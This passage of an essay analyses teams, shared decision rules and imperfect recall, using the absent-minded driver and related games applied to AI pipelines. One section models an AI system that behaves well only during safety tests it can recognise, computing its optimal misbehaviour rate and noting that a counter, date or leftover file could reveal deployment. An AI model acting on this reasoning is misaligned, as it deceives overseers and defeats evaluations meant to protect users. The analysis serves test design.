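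Real-valued actions wouldn't solve this problem. Mahajan and Yüksel discuss Witsenhausen's 1968 counterexample, in which one controller observes a random number exactly and can shift it at a cost. A second controller observes the shifted number with some noise and tries to cancel it. The system is linear, the randomness is normally distributed and the costs are quadratic, yet the best rules are not linear. The first controller's action affects both the number that needs cancelling and how much the second controller can learn about it. Mahajan and Yüksel call this signalling and attribute the lack of convexity to it.

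The two screeners from the previous section are static but discrete, and they get stuck a little less easily. Every row and every column of their score table contains the optimum, 3/4, so if a pair of deterministic rules scores 1/4, either screener can reach the optimum by changing only its own rule. The screeners can still get stuck if they randomise. If each flags with probability ½ whatever it reads, the pair scores ½, and neither can change that score alone.

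### Changing several decisions at once

Detwarasiti and Shachter formalise the tests between changing one rule and changing all of them. They call a plan k-stable if no change to any k of its decision rules raises the expected payoff. Stability for a larger k implies stability for every smaller k, and stability for all the decisions together is the same as optimality. In the pipeline, babbling is 1-stable but not 2-stable.

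The fire dispatcher from the previous section, who earns nothing unless all three units go, shows why the size of k can matter. Sending nobody yields 0, sending one unit yields −1 and sending two yields −2, so the plan of sending nobody is 2-stable. Reaching the best result, 0.5, requires changing all three decisions.

Ownership restricts which groups of decisions can change together. A single dispatcher who sends all three units can change all three decisions at once. If three fire stations each control one unit, they can be in an equilibrium with a payoff of 0, and the same can happen if one chief controls two units and another controls the third. Merging owners can remove equilibria from a common-payoff problem but never adds any, because every change that was possible before is still possible.

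Detwarasiti and Shachter's method for finding stable plans, Strategy Improvement, starts with the decisions divided into groups. It takes each group in turn and replaces its rules with the best possible combination, holding everything else fixed, until a full round brings no improvement. The method is an exhaustive search if all the decisions are in one group, and it is Lauritzen and Nilsson's Single Policy Updating if each decision is its own group. Single Policy Updating guarantees only that no change to one rule would help.

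Lauritzen and Nilsson say that starting from random rules is typically an advantage, but it doesn't help in the pipeline. If every probability is ½, the calls are already in a babbling equilibrium, and the first update is a tie between all four deterministic rules. If the tie goes to copying or inverting, the next update reaches the optimum. If it goes to a constant rule, the other call's update is also a tie, and the procedure can stop at ½.

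### The shipyard

Detwarasiti and Shachter test their methods on a shipyard with an efficient new dock and a less efficient old one. A supervisor decides whether to move some equipment from the new dock to the old one. A West manager and an East manager then each receive an offer for a ship and accept or reject it. Each manager knows what the supervisor did but not the other manager's price. The West price is high with probability 0.25. The East price is high with probability 0.9 if the West price is high, and 0.1 if the West price is low.

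There are 512 deterministic plans, and the best is worth 11.3. But updating one rule at a time from random rules ended at 10.8 in four of the six possible orders.

The payoffs in the paper's decision tree show how this happens. In one of the plans worth 10.8, the supervisor moves the equipment, the West manager accepts any price and the East manager accepts only a high one. If only the supervisor changes the plan, by leaving the equipment in place, the value falls to 10.7. If only the West manager changes it, by rejecting high prices when the equipment is left in place, the value stays at 10.8, because the supervisor always moves the equipment. Making both changes raises the value to 11.3. A high West price usually means a high East price too, and with the equipment left in place, filling only the East order earns 19, while filling both earns 15.

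The fault here lies in a response to something that never happens. Detwarasiti and Shachter's variation, Uniform Strategy Improvement, is designed to deal with this. It updates a manager's rule as if the supervisor chose at random, so the rule has to include a good response to both options. The supervisor can then compare the two properly. This works because a manager who can see what the supervisor did has the same best response however the supervisor chose.

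The new method reached 11.3 in all six orders, but it guarantees only that the supervisor and either manager can't improve the result by changing their rules together. A joint change by all three might still improve it. The two managers' rules depend on each other, as the two calls' rules do in the pipeline, and pretending that somebody randomises doesn't remove that dependence.

### How hard it is to find an optimum or an equilibrium

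So far a single owner has been able to choose a whole plan in advance and stick to it. Some game theorists think this gives a forgetful agent too much power. On the "multiselves" approach, which *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) reviews, an agent at one decision point cannot influence what it does at the others, so it can only choose the best action at that point, taking the rest of its policy as given. The result is a stage-by-stage equilibrium.

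When each decision has its own rule, this puts the single agent in the same position as a team. Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, note that one can read an agent's stage-by-stage equilibria as the Nash equilibria of a game with identical payoffs and a separate player for each situation the agent can distinguish. The one-agent pipeline then has a babbling equilibrium too. The claim that a single owner gets 1 therefore assumes that the agent can commit to both rules beforehand and remembers the plan even though it forgets the bit.

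A stage-by-stage equilibrium can be far worse than the best plan. *Imperfect-Recall Games* gives an example with two decisions, each left or right. The payoff is λ if both are right, 1 if both are left and 0 if they differ. Going left twice is an equilibrium however large λ is.

Finding an equilibrium is easier than finding an optimal plan. The table gives the main results for a single agent whose problem is written out as a full game tree. All the hardness results hold even without absent-mindedness, so they also apply to teams in which each member has its own rule.

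| Task | Difficulty | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether any plan reaches a target score | NP-hard | Tewolde and colleagues |
| Decide whether any stage-by-stage equilibrium reaches a target score | NP-hard | Tewolde and colleagues |
| Find one such equilibrium to very high precision | CLS-complete | Tewolde and colleagues |
| Find one such equilibrium to moderate precision | Polynomial time | *Imperfect-Recall Games* |

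No fast method solves every case of an NP-hard problem unless P = NP. CLS (Continuous Local Search) is a class of problems about improving a solution in small steps until no small step helps. Researchers believe its hardest problems have no fast general method either, but these problems can't be NP-hard unless NP = co-NP, which few expect.

For the first row, one of the proofs by Tewolde and colleagues starts from the problem of finding the best joint plan in a game with a common payoff, so the hardness of the one-agent problem follows directly from the hardness of the team problem.

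Absent-mindedness does matter for some other results. When several decisions share a rule, it is unclear whether an agent considering a change should assume the same change at the rule's other uses. *Imperfect-Recall Games* shows that if it should, finding an equilibrium to high precision is complete for the class PLS, which researchers believe is larger than CLS. If each decision has its own rule, the question doesn't arise and the CLS result applies.

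Tewolde and colleagues also show that, when a change at one use of a shared rule leaves the other uses unchanged, the stage-by-stage equilibria are exactly the points that satisfy the standard first-order conditions for maximizing the expected payoff. Gradient methods can stop at such points, which weakens the link between having one owner and getting the best score. If a developer trains both calls of the pipeline together by gradient ascent and starts exactly at babbling, the gradient is zero and training doesn't progress. Almost any disturbance restarts it, since raising a and b from 0 to 0.1 lifts the score from 0.5 to 0.505. In the left-right example with λ = 2, however, if both choices start at left and shift towards right by the same amount, the expected payoff stays below 1 until each goes right with a probability above two-thirds. One owner making small joint changes therefore stays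 stuck at left, as two owners would.

Ownership also affects how hard it is to find a best reply. Fox and colleagues study this in influence diagrams, which can be much smaller than the corresponding game trees. Suppose the diagram's structure is simple enough that a given plan's expected payoff is easy to compute. For an agent that owns many decisions, determining whether any of its policies scores above a given number is still NP-complete. This can be determined quickly if the agent owns a fixed number of decisions, each with few inputs. Splitting a pipeline between many owners makes each owner's problem easier, but solving these problems separately no longer guarantees the best overall result.

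### Why not pick the best equilibrium?

One might object that rational teammates would never babble, because they know the diagram, share the payoff, and can see that one equilibrium scores ½ and another scores 1. In the left-right example with λ = 1,000, it would be absurd for both to go left. If sensible teammates always pick the best equilibrium, the two models give the same answer.

People overwhelmingly do go right in games like this, so the objection has some merit, but it is hard to explain why that choice is correct. The definition of equilibrium gives each player a reason to go right only on the condition that the other will, and the same holds for going left. The other player's reasoning is just as conditional.

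Economists and philosophers who work on team reasoning, among them Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden, think a player should ask "What should we do?" instead of the standard question, "What should I do, given what the others will do?" The player then finds the best combination of actions and does its own part in it. This reasoning leads the player to go right without circularity.

In effect, though, team reasoning uses the one-agent model's test, because each member compares whole plans, including changes to rules it doesn't own. If we have good grounds to think that the components of a pipeline reason this way, we needn't worry about the ½ equilibrium. But the shared payoff alone doesn't give us those grounds. Two components can have identical payoffs and still treat each other's behaviour as fixed, as happens when a training procedure updates one while freezing the other.

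Team reasoning can also fail when several plans tie for best. In the pipeline, copying twice and inverting twice both score 1. If each call picks one of these plans at random and does its part, their choices match half the time. They score 1 when they match and 0 otherwise, so the average is ½, the same as babbling. The average falls with a larger alphabet. If the input is one of ten equally likely symbols and the message can be any of the ten, there are 10! perfect codes, or about 3.6 million. A sender and a receiver who each choose one at random get the right symbol a tenth of the time, which is no better than guessing.

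In practice, copying is the obvious choice when both calls use the labels 0 and 1, so the tie may be easy to break. But this depends on the labels, and nothing in the diagram makes one labelling more natural than another. If the message had to be a colour, there would be no obvious code.

The team needs to agree on a plan beforehand, and standard definitions of a team don't include such an agreement. Mahajan and Yüksel define a team as decision makers with a common goal who agree on the possible actions and policies and on the probabilities. Members can agree on all of this without agreeing on a plan. Detwarasiti and Shachter say that the team should commit to an optimal plan, which assumes that it has some way to do so.

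Team members may not be able to find the best equilibrium even if they can talk beforehand. The best plan is an equilibrium, so finding the best equilibrium is as hard as finding the best plan. This is why the first two rows of the table match. In a large problem, the team may have to settle for a good plan that all its members can find.

The objection is therefore strong when one developer designs all the components of a pipeline and tests them together, because that developer can choose the whole plan, break any ties and assign each component its part. It is weak when different companies build the components and each tunes its own against whatever the others already do. Each component could then be the best possible response to the rest while the pipeline is still in a babbling equilibrium.

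## One rule used at several decisions

So far, each decision could have its own rule. But when a script sends the same prompt to the same model twice, one rule has to govern both calls, with a fresh random draw each time. *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) gave the standard example of such a problem, the absent-minded driver.

### The driver as two identical calls

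A driver sits in a bar at night, planning her way home. The second motorway exit leads home, which is worth 4 to her. The first leads to a disastrous area, worth 0. If she passes both exits, she spends the night in a motel, worth 1. The exits look the same, and when she reaches one she can't tell whether she has already passed the other.

The pipeline version has the same payoffs. A script prompts a model to choose between continuing and stopping. Stopping at the first call earns 0. If the model continues, the script sends the same prompt again with no record of the first call. At this second call, stopping earns 4 and continuing earns 1.

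Let p be the probability of continuing, which has to be the same both times. The expected payoff is

4 · p(1 − p) + 1 · p² = 4p − 3p².

The slope of the expected payoff, 4 − 6p, is zero at p = 2/3, so the best rule is to continue with probability 2/3, which gives an expected payoff of 4/3. Always stopping gives 0 and always continuing gives 1. Tossing a fair coin at each exit gives 1.25, which is also better than either deterministic rule.

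Randomising never helped when each decision had its own rule. The averaging argument behind that result fails here because the rule is used twice, so the payoff depends on p squared. Piccione and Rubinstein, building on work by Isbell from 1957, show that randomising helps only with absent-mindedness. They also show that for any absent-minded problem, some payoffs make randomising strictly better. It's enough to reward one outcome that requires different actions at two uses of the same rule, since no deterministic rule can reach that outcome.

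The two draws have to be independent. A mixed policy randomises only once, in the bar, between "always exit" and "always continue". These give payoffs of 0 and 1, so the policy's expected payoff is at most 1. In the pipeline, sampling each call separately makes the draws independent. If a fixed random seed makes both calls return the same answer, the policy is mixed and the expected payoff can't exceed 1.

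### A change of mind on the road

Suppose first that the driver can't randomise. In the bar she plans never to exit, which earns 1. When she reaches an exit, she reasons that she is equally likely to be at either one, because her plan takes her past both. Exiting would earn 0 or 4, an average of 2, so she now wants to exit. She has learned nothing new, since she knew in the bar that she would reach an exit. Acting on this reasoning would also make it wrong, because a driver who leaves at every exit only ever reaches the first one, where leaving earns 0.

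Randomising doesn't remove the conflict. A driver who continues with probability 2/3 reaches the first exit on every trip and the second on two trips out of three. Of every five exits she reaches, three are first exits, so she should believe with probability 3/5 that she is at the first. If she now picks a new p for this exit and any later one, she expects

(3/5)(4p − 3p²) + (2/5)(4 − 3p).

This is highest at p = 1/3, where it equals 1.8, compared with 1.6 at p = 2/3, so she wants to exit twice as often as she planned. Yet a driver who uses p = 1/3 from the start earns 1 on average, less than the 4/3 she expected in the bar from p = 2/3.

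More generally, if she believes with probability a that she is at the first exit, the best new p is (7a − 3)/(6a), or 0 if that is negative. This equals 2/3 only if a = 1, meaning she is sure she hasn't passed an exit yet. The only rule she would never want to revise in this way is p = 4/9, which earns about 1.19, less than the plan she made in the bar.

Piccione and Rubinstein consider another way to form the driver's belief, which splits the probability of each whole trip equally among the exits on that trip. The driver then assigns 2/3 to the first exit and wants p = 5/12, so the conflict remains. This method can also lead someone to accept a bet that loses money on average. Suppose a fair coin decides whether she faces a situation once or twice, and she can't tell which occasion she is in. The method gives her an even chance of being in the one-occasion case, so she accepts a bet that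 pays $1.10 in that case and costs $1 otherwise. But if she is offered the bet on every occasion, she wins $1.10 half the time and loses $2 half the time.

The calculation that favours 1/3 is wrong because it applies the new rule to the present and future but not to the past. It assumes that if she is at the second exit, she passed the first by continuing with probability 2/3. But she had the same information at the first exit, so the same reasoning would have changed her rule there too.

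### Choosing only the current action

Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, accept that the considerations in the bar and on the road differ but deny any inconsistency. They argue that a driver at one exit can decide only what to do there, though she knows that the same reasoning applies at the other exit. So she should hold the other exit's rule fixed at p = 2/3 and compare her two current actions.

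If she is at the first exit, continuing takes her to the second, where the rule earns 2/3 · 1 + 1/3 · 4 = 2 on average. The comparison is then:

- Exiting earns 3/5 · 0 + 2/5 · 4 = 8/5.
- Continuing earns 3/5 · 2 + 2/5 · 1 = 8/5.

She gains nothing by favouring either action, so she has no reason to leave the plan. Any other rule would give her a reason to leave it. If the rule continues with probability p, and her belief matches it, the advantage of continuing over exiting is (4 − 6p)/(1 + p). She would therefore rather continue when p is below 2/3 and exit when p is above 2/3.

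The formula also shows that neither deterministic rule passes the test, even though one of them is the best the driver can do without a random device. A driver who always continues prefers to exit this once, and a driver who always exits prefers to continue this once. Piccione and Rubinstein think the paradox is strongest in this deterministic version, and they see no reason to assume that a random device is always available.

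Piccione and Rubinstein call the one-exit-at-a-time test the modified multiself approach, because it treats the driver at each exit as a separate self, and they prove that a best plan always passes it. But they don't accept that it is the only correct reading. In their reply to the critics, *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), they ask why the driver should regard a change of action as a one-off when she knows she may soon face the same situation again.

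Their reply includes a version of the problem in which a computer program chooses the driver's lottery at each exit. After the program runs, she can type Y to accept its output, or N to erase the program and install one that continues with some fixed probability from then on. Suppose the program recommends continuing with probability 2/3, and the replacement would continue with probability 1/3. If the driver assumes that she typed Y at any earlier exit, the earlier figures apply, and N is worth 1.8 while Y is worth 1.6. In this version she controls more than her current action, because typing N also changes what happens later.

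Even so, typing N is a bad policy. A driver who always follows this calculation will type N at the first exit on every trip and earn 1. The figure of 1.8 depends on her having typed Y earlier, which is false of anyone who acts on the calculation. So the Aumann test doesn't cover every kind of control a driver might have, but this case gives her no good reason to abandon her plan.

A post on the forum LessWrong, also titled *The Absent-Minded Driver*, argues more simply that the driver should work out the best plan again at each exit and carry it out. Piccione and Rubinstein themselves call commitment to that plan "obviously the normative rule of behavior". This is most of what the developer of a pipeline needs to know. The developer chooses the model and the prompt before the run, like the driver planning in the bar, and should aim for p = 2/3. The debate matters more for predicting the behaviour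 of a model that reasons about its own situation at each call and might conclude that it should depart from the rule.

### Causal and evidential equilibria

This disagreement comes from two theories of rational choice. Causal decision theory evaluates an action by what it causes, so a driver who departs from her rule at one exit changes nothing at the other. Evidential decision theory also counts what an action indicates, and departing from the rule at one exit is strong evidence that she does the same wherever she faces the same choice. In most puzzles where the two theories disagree, the link between the choices comes from someone who predicts what the agent will do. LessWrong's wiki entry *Absent-Minded Driver dilemma* notes that the driver's poor memory creates this link without a predictor.

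Each theory gives a test for a plan. A plan is a causal equilibrium if the agent can't gain by changing one rule at a single decision, with the rest of the plan fixed. It is an evidential equilibrium if the agent can't gain by changing one rule at every decision that uses it. Every best plan is an evidential equilibrium, and every evidential equilibrium is a causal one. If each decision has its own rule, the two tests are the same.

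Each theory also needs a suitable method of forming beliefs. Tewolde and colleagues pair causal theory with counting exits, which gave the driver her probability of 3/5, and evidential theory with assigning probabilities to whole trips. Every trip reaches an exit, so arriving at one doesn't change the trips' probabilities, and the evidential driver maximises 4p − 3p² on the road just as she did in the bar. Both pairings lead to p = 2/3.

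Mixing them causes double counting. Suppose the driver applies a new p to every exit, including past ones, but still counts exits when forming her beliefs. A commenter on the LessWrong post worked out that she maximises (8p − 6p²)/(1 + p), which peaks at about 0.53. This formula counts the payoff from a trip past both exits twice, although the driver receives it only once.

On the two-exit motorway, 2/3 is the only equilibrium of either kind, but with three exits the causal and evidential equilibria can differ. In an example from *Imperfect-Recall Games*, a driver earns 6 for leaving at the third of three identical exits and nothing otherwise. If she continues with probability p at each exit, her expected payoff is 6p²(1 − p). Always exiting earns 0, but it is a causal equilibrium because a single departure from the rule only takes her to the second exit, where she leaves and still earns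 nothing. It is not an evidential equilibrium, because tossing a coin at every exit earns 0.75. The best rule continues with probability 2/3 and earns 8/9.

When one agent has a single rule, as these drivers do, its evidential equilibria are exactly its best plans. This no longer holds with a second rule. In an example by Tewolde and colleagues, one shared rule chooses among L, C and R, and a separate rule then chooses X or Y. The payoff is 5 for L, then R, then X; 1 for R immediately followed by Y; and 0 for anything else. Always choosing R and then Y earns 1, and changing either rule alone doesn't help. The best plan chooses L and R with equal probability and then X, which earns 5/4. So an evidential agent can still settle on a plan that isn't its best, for the same reason as the team that babbles, because improving on it requires changing two rules at once.

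For a trained model, the evidential test is the right one for an update to the weights, because the update affects every call that uses them. The causal test applies when an operator overrides the output of a single call and leaves the rest alone. The two tests agree about very small changes, because the effect of slightly shifting a shared rule is the sum of the effects of shifting each use separately with the rest held fixed. For the driver, the advantage of continuing is (4 − 6p)/(1 + p), and she reaches 1 + p exits per trip on average. Multiplying the two gives 4 − 6p, the slope of her expected payoff as she plans in the bar.

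Shared rules can make the payoff a complicated polynomial in the rules' probabilities. If a rule acts three times on one path, for example, its probabilities can enter the payoff as cubes, and any polynomial can arise from some problem of this kind. In *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 61 test problems to find out which methods work in practice. A commercial solver that guarantees the best plan failed on all but tiny cases, so they searched for causal equilibria instead. The most successful methods used regret matching, which favours actions in proportion to how much better they would have done so far. These methods were often orders of magnitude faster than gradient ascent, and their plans were at least as good.

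### Splitting the driver in two

One way to escape the puzzle is to deny that one agent makes both decisions. But what replaces the driver matters a great deal.

Suppose one agent sits at the first exit and another at the second, and each knows where it is. If the first continues with probability p and the second with probability q, the expected payoff is 4p − 3pq. The first agent should always continue and the second should always exit, which earns 4. This is three times what the driver can earn. The gain comes from knowing which exit it is, not from having two agents. A single driver who keeps a tally of the exits on her dashboard also earns 4, and so does a single model that sees "call 1" or "call 2" in its prompt.

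Gilboa (1997), in *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox*, splits the driver more carefully, into two agents who are equally likely to act first. Neither agent knows its position or controls the other. He argues that in a properly formulated decision problem, no path contains two choices that the decision maker cannot tell apart. *On the Foundations of Dynamic Games and Probability* (2025), a general theory of games, includes the same restriction and calls it the Heraclitus property.

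If the agents continue with probabilities p and q, the expected payoff is the average over the two possible orders:

½(4p − 3pq) + ½(4q − 3pq) = 2p + 2q − 3pq.

When p = q, this becomes 4p − 3p², the driver's payoff. The best common rule is again 2/3, which gives a payoff of 4/3. It is also an equilibrium, because if the second agent uses q = 2/3, the payoff is 2p + 4/3 − 2p = 4/3 whatever the first agent does, so neither agent can gain by changing alone.

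The agents can gain by changing p and q in opposite directions. If p rises to 2/3 + ε and q falls to 2/3 − ε, the payoff rises to 4/3 + 3ε². If both change by ε in the same direction, it falls to 4/3 − 3ε². So the symmetric solution is a maximum when p and q must be equal, but a minimum along the line where one rises as much as the other falls. In the best pair of rules, one agent always continues and the other always exits. This earns 4 if the agent who continues comes first and 0 otherwise, for an average of 2.

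Piccione and Rubinstein point out that the original driver could never earn that 2. They also doubt that anyone would think of the driver as two selves in random order, each taking the other's choice as given. The first objection matters more for modelling because it shows that Gilboa's two agents have information the driver lacks. Neither agent knows its position, but each knows which agent it is and can act on that. A single driver could also earn 2 if someone shuffled two cards marked "continue" and "exit" and handed her one at each exit.

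Such labels cannot raise the expected payoff above 2 if they reveal nothing about position. The order is random, so "continue, then exit" and "exit, then continue" are equally likely, and neither can have a probability above ½. The table lists the cases.

| Who decides | What can vary the rule | Best expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| One driver | Nothing | 4/3 |
| Two agents in random order, forced to use the same rule | Nothing | 4/3 |
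| Two agents in random order, each with its own rule | Which agent is deciding | 2 |
| Two agents at known exits | Position | 4 |
| One driver with a tally | Position | 4 |

Splitting the agent therefore preserves the problem only if the resulting agents must use the same rule and know neither their order nor any label that distinguishes them. Piccione and Rubinstein credit Isbell with a natural example, an organisation whose agents share its interests and act at different times on common instructions. The organisation may have to keep the instructions simple, or its agents may have trouble communicating. Giving the two agents separate rules adds information even if neither agent ever learns where it is.

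Gilboa's version has the practical advantage that people can play it. *Absent-minded drivers in the lab* (2000) argues that standard experimental methods can't make subjects absent-minded, so the experiment used his two-agent game. When subjects repeatedly met new random partners, their behaviour strongly supported the equilibrium that matches the driver's plan. Random partners make it difficult for a pair to settle into one player who continues and one who exits, so the matching probably helped force a common rule. The result is evidence about what independent players learn to do, and it can't show how a person who had really forgotten would reason.

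### Symmetric teams

Gilboa's game is a small example of a general result about teams with interchangeable members. In *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2022) study games with a common payoff in which certain players can swap places without changing the payoff. They prove that if these players are required to share a rule, and no small change to the shared rule improves the payoff, then no player can gain by changing its own rule alone, however large the change.

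The proof is simple for two agents with two actions each, where p is the probability of choosing the first action. If both agents raise p slightly, the payoff changes, to first order, by twice as much as if only one does, because the agents are interchangeable. At a peak between 0 and 1, the joint change has no first-order effect, so the single change has none either. With the other agent's rule fixed, the payoff is linear in p, so a zero slope at the peak means the payoff is the same for every p that agent could choose.

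Emmons and colleagues illustrate the result with two self-driving taxis that each choose between a group going home and a group going to work. The payoff is 2 if they serve different groups and 1 if they both go to the same one. If the taxis must use the same rule, their best option is for each to toss a coin, which earns 1.5 on average. Neither taxi can improve on this by changing only its own rule, but they could earn 2 by agreeing to serve different groups.

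The converse of the theorem is false. Suppose both groups are so large that each needs both taxis, and the payoff is 1 if the taxis go to the same place and 0 otherwise. Tossing coins is still an equilibrium, but its expected payoff is only ½, the lowest of any shared rule. An analyst who checks only for equilibrium can't tell this case from the previous one.

For a broad class of games, Emmons and colleagues show that a locally best shared rule remains locally best when players change their rules together in different ways exactly when every player acts deterministically. The driver's rule randomises, so it does not remain locally best. This could matter to a developer who trains two copies of a model with shared weights and then lets each copy train separately. In Gilboa's game, if one copy's probability of continuing drifts slightly above 2/3 and the other's slightly below, following the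 slope of the expected score moves them further apart until one copy always continues and the other always stops. The expected score rises from 4/3 to 2, but the copies no longer follow the rule the developer tested.

Using a shared random rule to imitate different roles can also be a mistake. Emmons and colleagues describe ten robots that each choose a, b or c. The team earns 1 if all choose a, and slightly more than 1 if exactly one chooses b and the other nine choose c. If identical robots aim for the second outcome, their best rule is to choose b with probability 0.1 and c otherwise, which succeeds only about 39 per cent of the time. They should all choose a instead, and this rule is stable because no robot randomises.

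Sharing weights is a handicap only when two decisions call for different actions and nothing in the input distinguishes them. If the input includes the call number, a single rule that maps "call 1" to continue and "call 2" to stop earns the full 4. Emmons and colleagues note that agents sharing a rule can still behave differently, because each responds to what it observes. They also extend their result to agents with different abilities or starting points, provided that someone chooses the rules before knowing which agent will get which role and every agent is equally likely to get each role. They quote earlier experimental work on learned communication that found sharing parameters "crucial for reaching the optimal protocol".

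### Memoryless policies

Reinforcement learning often applies one rule at many steps. In a Markov game, each player repeatedly observes a state, acts and collects a reward, and the next state depends only on the current state and actions. A player with a memoryless policy chooses actions based only on the current observation, and a player with a stationary policy follows the same rule at every step. Fox and colleagues mention such policies as a reason for influence diagrams to allow imperfect recall. If a player follows a stationary policy for 100 steps, the diagram has 100 decision nodes for that player and a single decision-rule node with an arrow to each.

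This restriction is harmless in one standard case. If a player sees the full state, the game continues indefinitely with rewards discounted at a constant rate, and the other players also use stationary memoryless policies, then some deterministic memoryless policy is as good as any policy with memory. Once the player knows the current state, remembering the past doesn't help predict the future.

The absent-minded driver shows what happens when two states look the same. A deadline can have a similar effect even when the player sees the state perfectly. Suppose a tree gives fruit worth 1 in each round that it stands, or timber worth 3 in the round when its owner fells it, and there are two rounds. The best plan is to pick fruit first and fell the tree second, which earns 4. A memoryless owner sees a standing tree and has to apply the same rule in either round. If she picks fruit with probability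 p, she expects

3(1 − p) + 4p(1 − p) + 2p² = 3 + p − 2p²,

which is highest at p = ¼ and equals 3.125. The owner is a driver with different payoffs, and a round counter would again solve her problem.

This holds whether one owner forgets the round or a different caretaker arrives each round with the same instructions. If each round's caretaker gets separate instructions, the result is 4 again, because the instructions then contain the counter.

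### When a test looks like deployment

A developer may want a system to be unable to tell its decisions apart. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues give the example of safety testing in simulation. An AI system that can recognise a test can behave well only while it is being tested, as Volkswagen's diesel software did in emissions tests. A reliable test therefore has to look like real use, and the system must not remember whether it has already been tested.

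The driver's payoffs fit this situation. Suppose a system faces one test and then, if it behaves well, one real task. It earns 0 if it misbehaves in the test, because it is then shut down. It earns 1 if it behaves well in both, and 4 if it misbehaves only in the real task. If it can recognise the test, it behaves well there, misbehaves in the real task and earns 4. If it can't tell the two apart, its best rule is to behave well with probability 2/3 each time. It then misbehaves in the test with probability 1/3, and reaches the real task and misbehaves there with probability 2/9.

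The developer can do better by adding tests. Let there be n tests, all indistinguishable from the real task, and let misbehaving in the real task earn v, where v is more than 1. The system's expected payoff is

v · pⁿ(1 − p) + pⁿ⁺¹,

which is highest at p = nv/((n + 1)(v − 1)), or at p = 1 if that fraction is 1 or more. The system does best by always behaving whenever v is at most n + 1. With v = 4, three tests are enough.

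This calculation assumes that the system has no clue about where it is. A counter, a date or a leftover file could let it use different rules at different decisions, and it could then earn 4 however many tests it had to pass.

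## Playing against an opponent: existence and shared randomness

The pipelines so far had no opponent trying to lower the score, so the best plan was always an equilibrium, whichever agents owned the decisions. When a single forgetful agent faces an opponent, the game may have no equilibrium. Wichardt (2008) showed this with a counterexample in *Existence of Nash equilibria in finite extensive form games with imperfect recall*, and *Imperfect-Recall Games* presents a variation of it as a penalty shoot-out.

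### A shooter who forgets

The shooter picks left or right before the whistle. She then forgets her choice and picks again just before kicking. The goalkeeper dives left or right without seeing either pick. If her two picks match and he dives the other way, she gets 3, and otherwise she gets −1. The game is zero-sum, so the goalkeeper gets the opposite amount.

An AI pipeline can face the same problem. Suppose one call chooses which of two servers to inspect, and a later call, with no record of that choice, loads the access key for one of them. An intruder hides on one of the servers. The payoff is 3 if the key matches the inspected server and the intruder is there, and −1 otherwise. The pipeline succeeds by finding the intruder, while the shooter succeeds by avoiding the goalkeeper, but the games differ only in how the opponent's two options are labelled.

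Let p and q be the probabilities that the shooter goes left at her first and second picks, and k the probability that the goalkeeper dives left. Her expected payoff is

EU = −1 + 4[pq(1 − k) + (1 − p)(1 − q)k].

If everyone tosses a fair coin at every decision, her picks agree half the time and the goalkeeper goes the wrong way in half of those cases, so she scores one time in four and averages 0. If she instead goes left both times, she scores half the time and averages 1, so tossing coins is not an equilibrium. But if she always goes left, the goalkeeper does best to dive left, which gives her a reason to go right, and so on.

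No other combination of behavioural policies works either. The goalkeeper compares pq, the probability of left twice, with (1 − p)(1 − q), the probability of right twice. There are three cases:

- If p + q is more than 1, left twice is more likely, so he always dives left. Her only best reply is to go right twice, which makes p + q equal to 0.
- If p + q is less than 1, the same argument applies with the sides swapped.
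- If p + q = 1, he doesn't care which way he dives, and her expected payoff is −1 + 4p(1 − p) = −(2p − 1)². This is never above 0, but she could earn at least 1 by always choosing the side he covers less often.

The game has no near-equilibrium either. The shooter can guarantee herself at most 0 if the goalkeeper knows her rules, while the goalkeeper can hold her to no less than 1 if she knows his. *Imperfect-Recall Games* proves that a zero-sum game has an equilibrium exactly when these two numbers are equal. Here they differ by 1, so whatever rules the players use, at least one of them can gain ½ or more by switching.

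### Two versions of matching pennies

Fox and colleagues prove the same kind of result with Bob's two games of matching pennies. Forgetful Bob submits a move in advance and later confirms it, and he forfeits if the two moves differ. He gets 1 for a win and −1 for a loss or a forfeit, so his game is the shoot-out with a smaller prize. If he tosses a coin for each move and his opponent, Alice, tosses one for hers, he earns −½ on average. Any plan that made his two moves agree would earn him an average of 0 against her coin toss.

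Absent-minded Bob has one rule for whether to keep his coin on heads or turn it over, and he loses 2 if he keeps it and then turns it. Alice is willing to randomise only if Bob's coin is equally likely to end up as heads or tails. That requires Bob to randomise too, so he sometimes loses the 2 and his average payoff falls below 0. But against any policy of Alice's, he can average at least 0 by choosing the better of always keeping and always turning. If Alice doesn't randomise, Bob's best reply is deterministic, and she then wants to switch.

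The usual proof that equilibria exist fails in both games because it requires every average of best replies to be a best reply. Against a goalkeeper who dives each way half the time, choosing left twice and choosing right twice are both best replies worth 1. Averaging their probabilities gives p = q = ½, which is worth 0, because separate draws can produce left followed by right, which neither plan allows.

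Sufficient recall guarantees an equilibrium in behavioural policies, but neither version of Bob has it. Fox and colleagues also show that an equilibrium in mixed policies always exists, and that there is an equilibrium in deterministic rules if there is no cycle among the decision-rule nodes, whoever owns them.

### Splitting the shooter

Suppose one teammate now makes the first pick and another makes the second, and both receive the shooter's payoff. Each player makes only one decision, so sufficient recall holds trivially and an equilibrium exists.

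Tossing a coin at every decision is now an equilibrium. Whichever side one teammate picks, the other matches it half the time and the goalkeeper is on the opposite side half the time, so the team scores one time in four and averages 0. Neither teammate can therefore gain by changing strategy alone. The goalkeeper can't gain either, because the teammates both pick left as often as they both pick right.

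In another equilibrium, the goalkeeper always dives left and both teammates always pick left, which earns the teammates −1. If one teammate switches to right, their picks disagree and the payoff is still −1. If the goalkeeper switches, the teammates score. The teammates would earn 3 by switching together, but neither can do this alone. Always choosing right is also an equilibrium for the three players, and checking the three cases again shows that there are no others.

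Splitting the shooter into two teammates doesn't change the payoffs or the available rules. It secures an equilibrium only because the test now excludes joint deviations. If both teammates go left with probability ½ + ε while the goalkeeper keeps tossing a coin, they gain 4ε², which reaches 1 when they always go left. That gain would give a single owner a reason to change the plan, but it doesn't count in the team's test. The equilibrium at −1, the lowest payoff in the game, passes the test for the same reason.

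This suits calls that separate companies tune independently. If one developer retrains both calls together, relying on the coin-tossing equilibrium would be a mistake, because the developer can find the joint change. The intruder can then respond to that change, and neither side has a stable plan.

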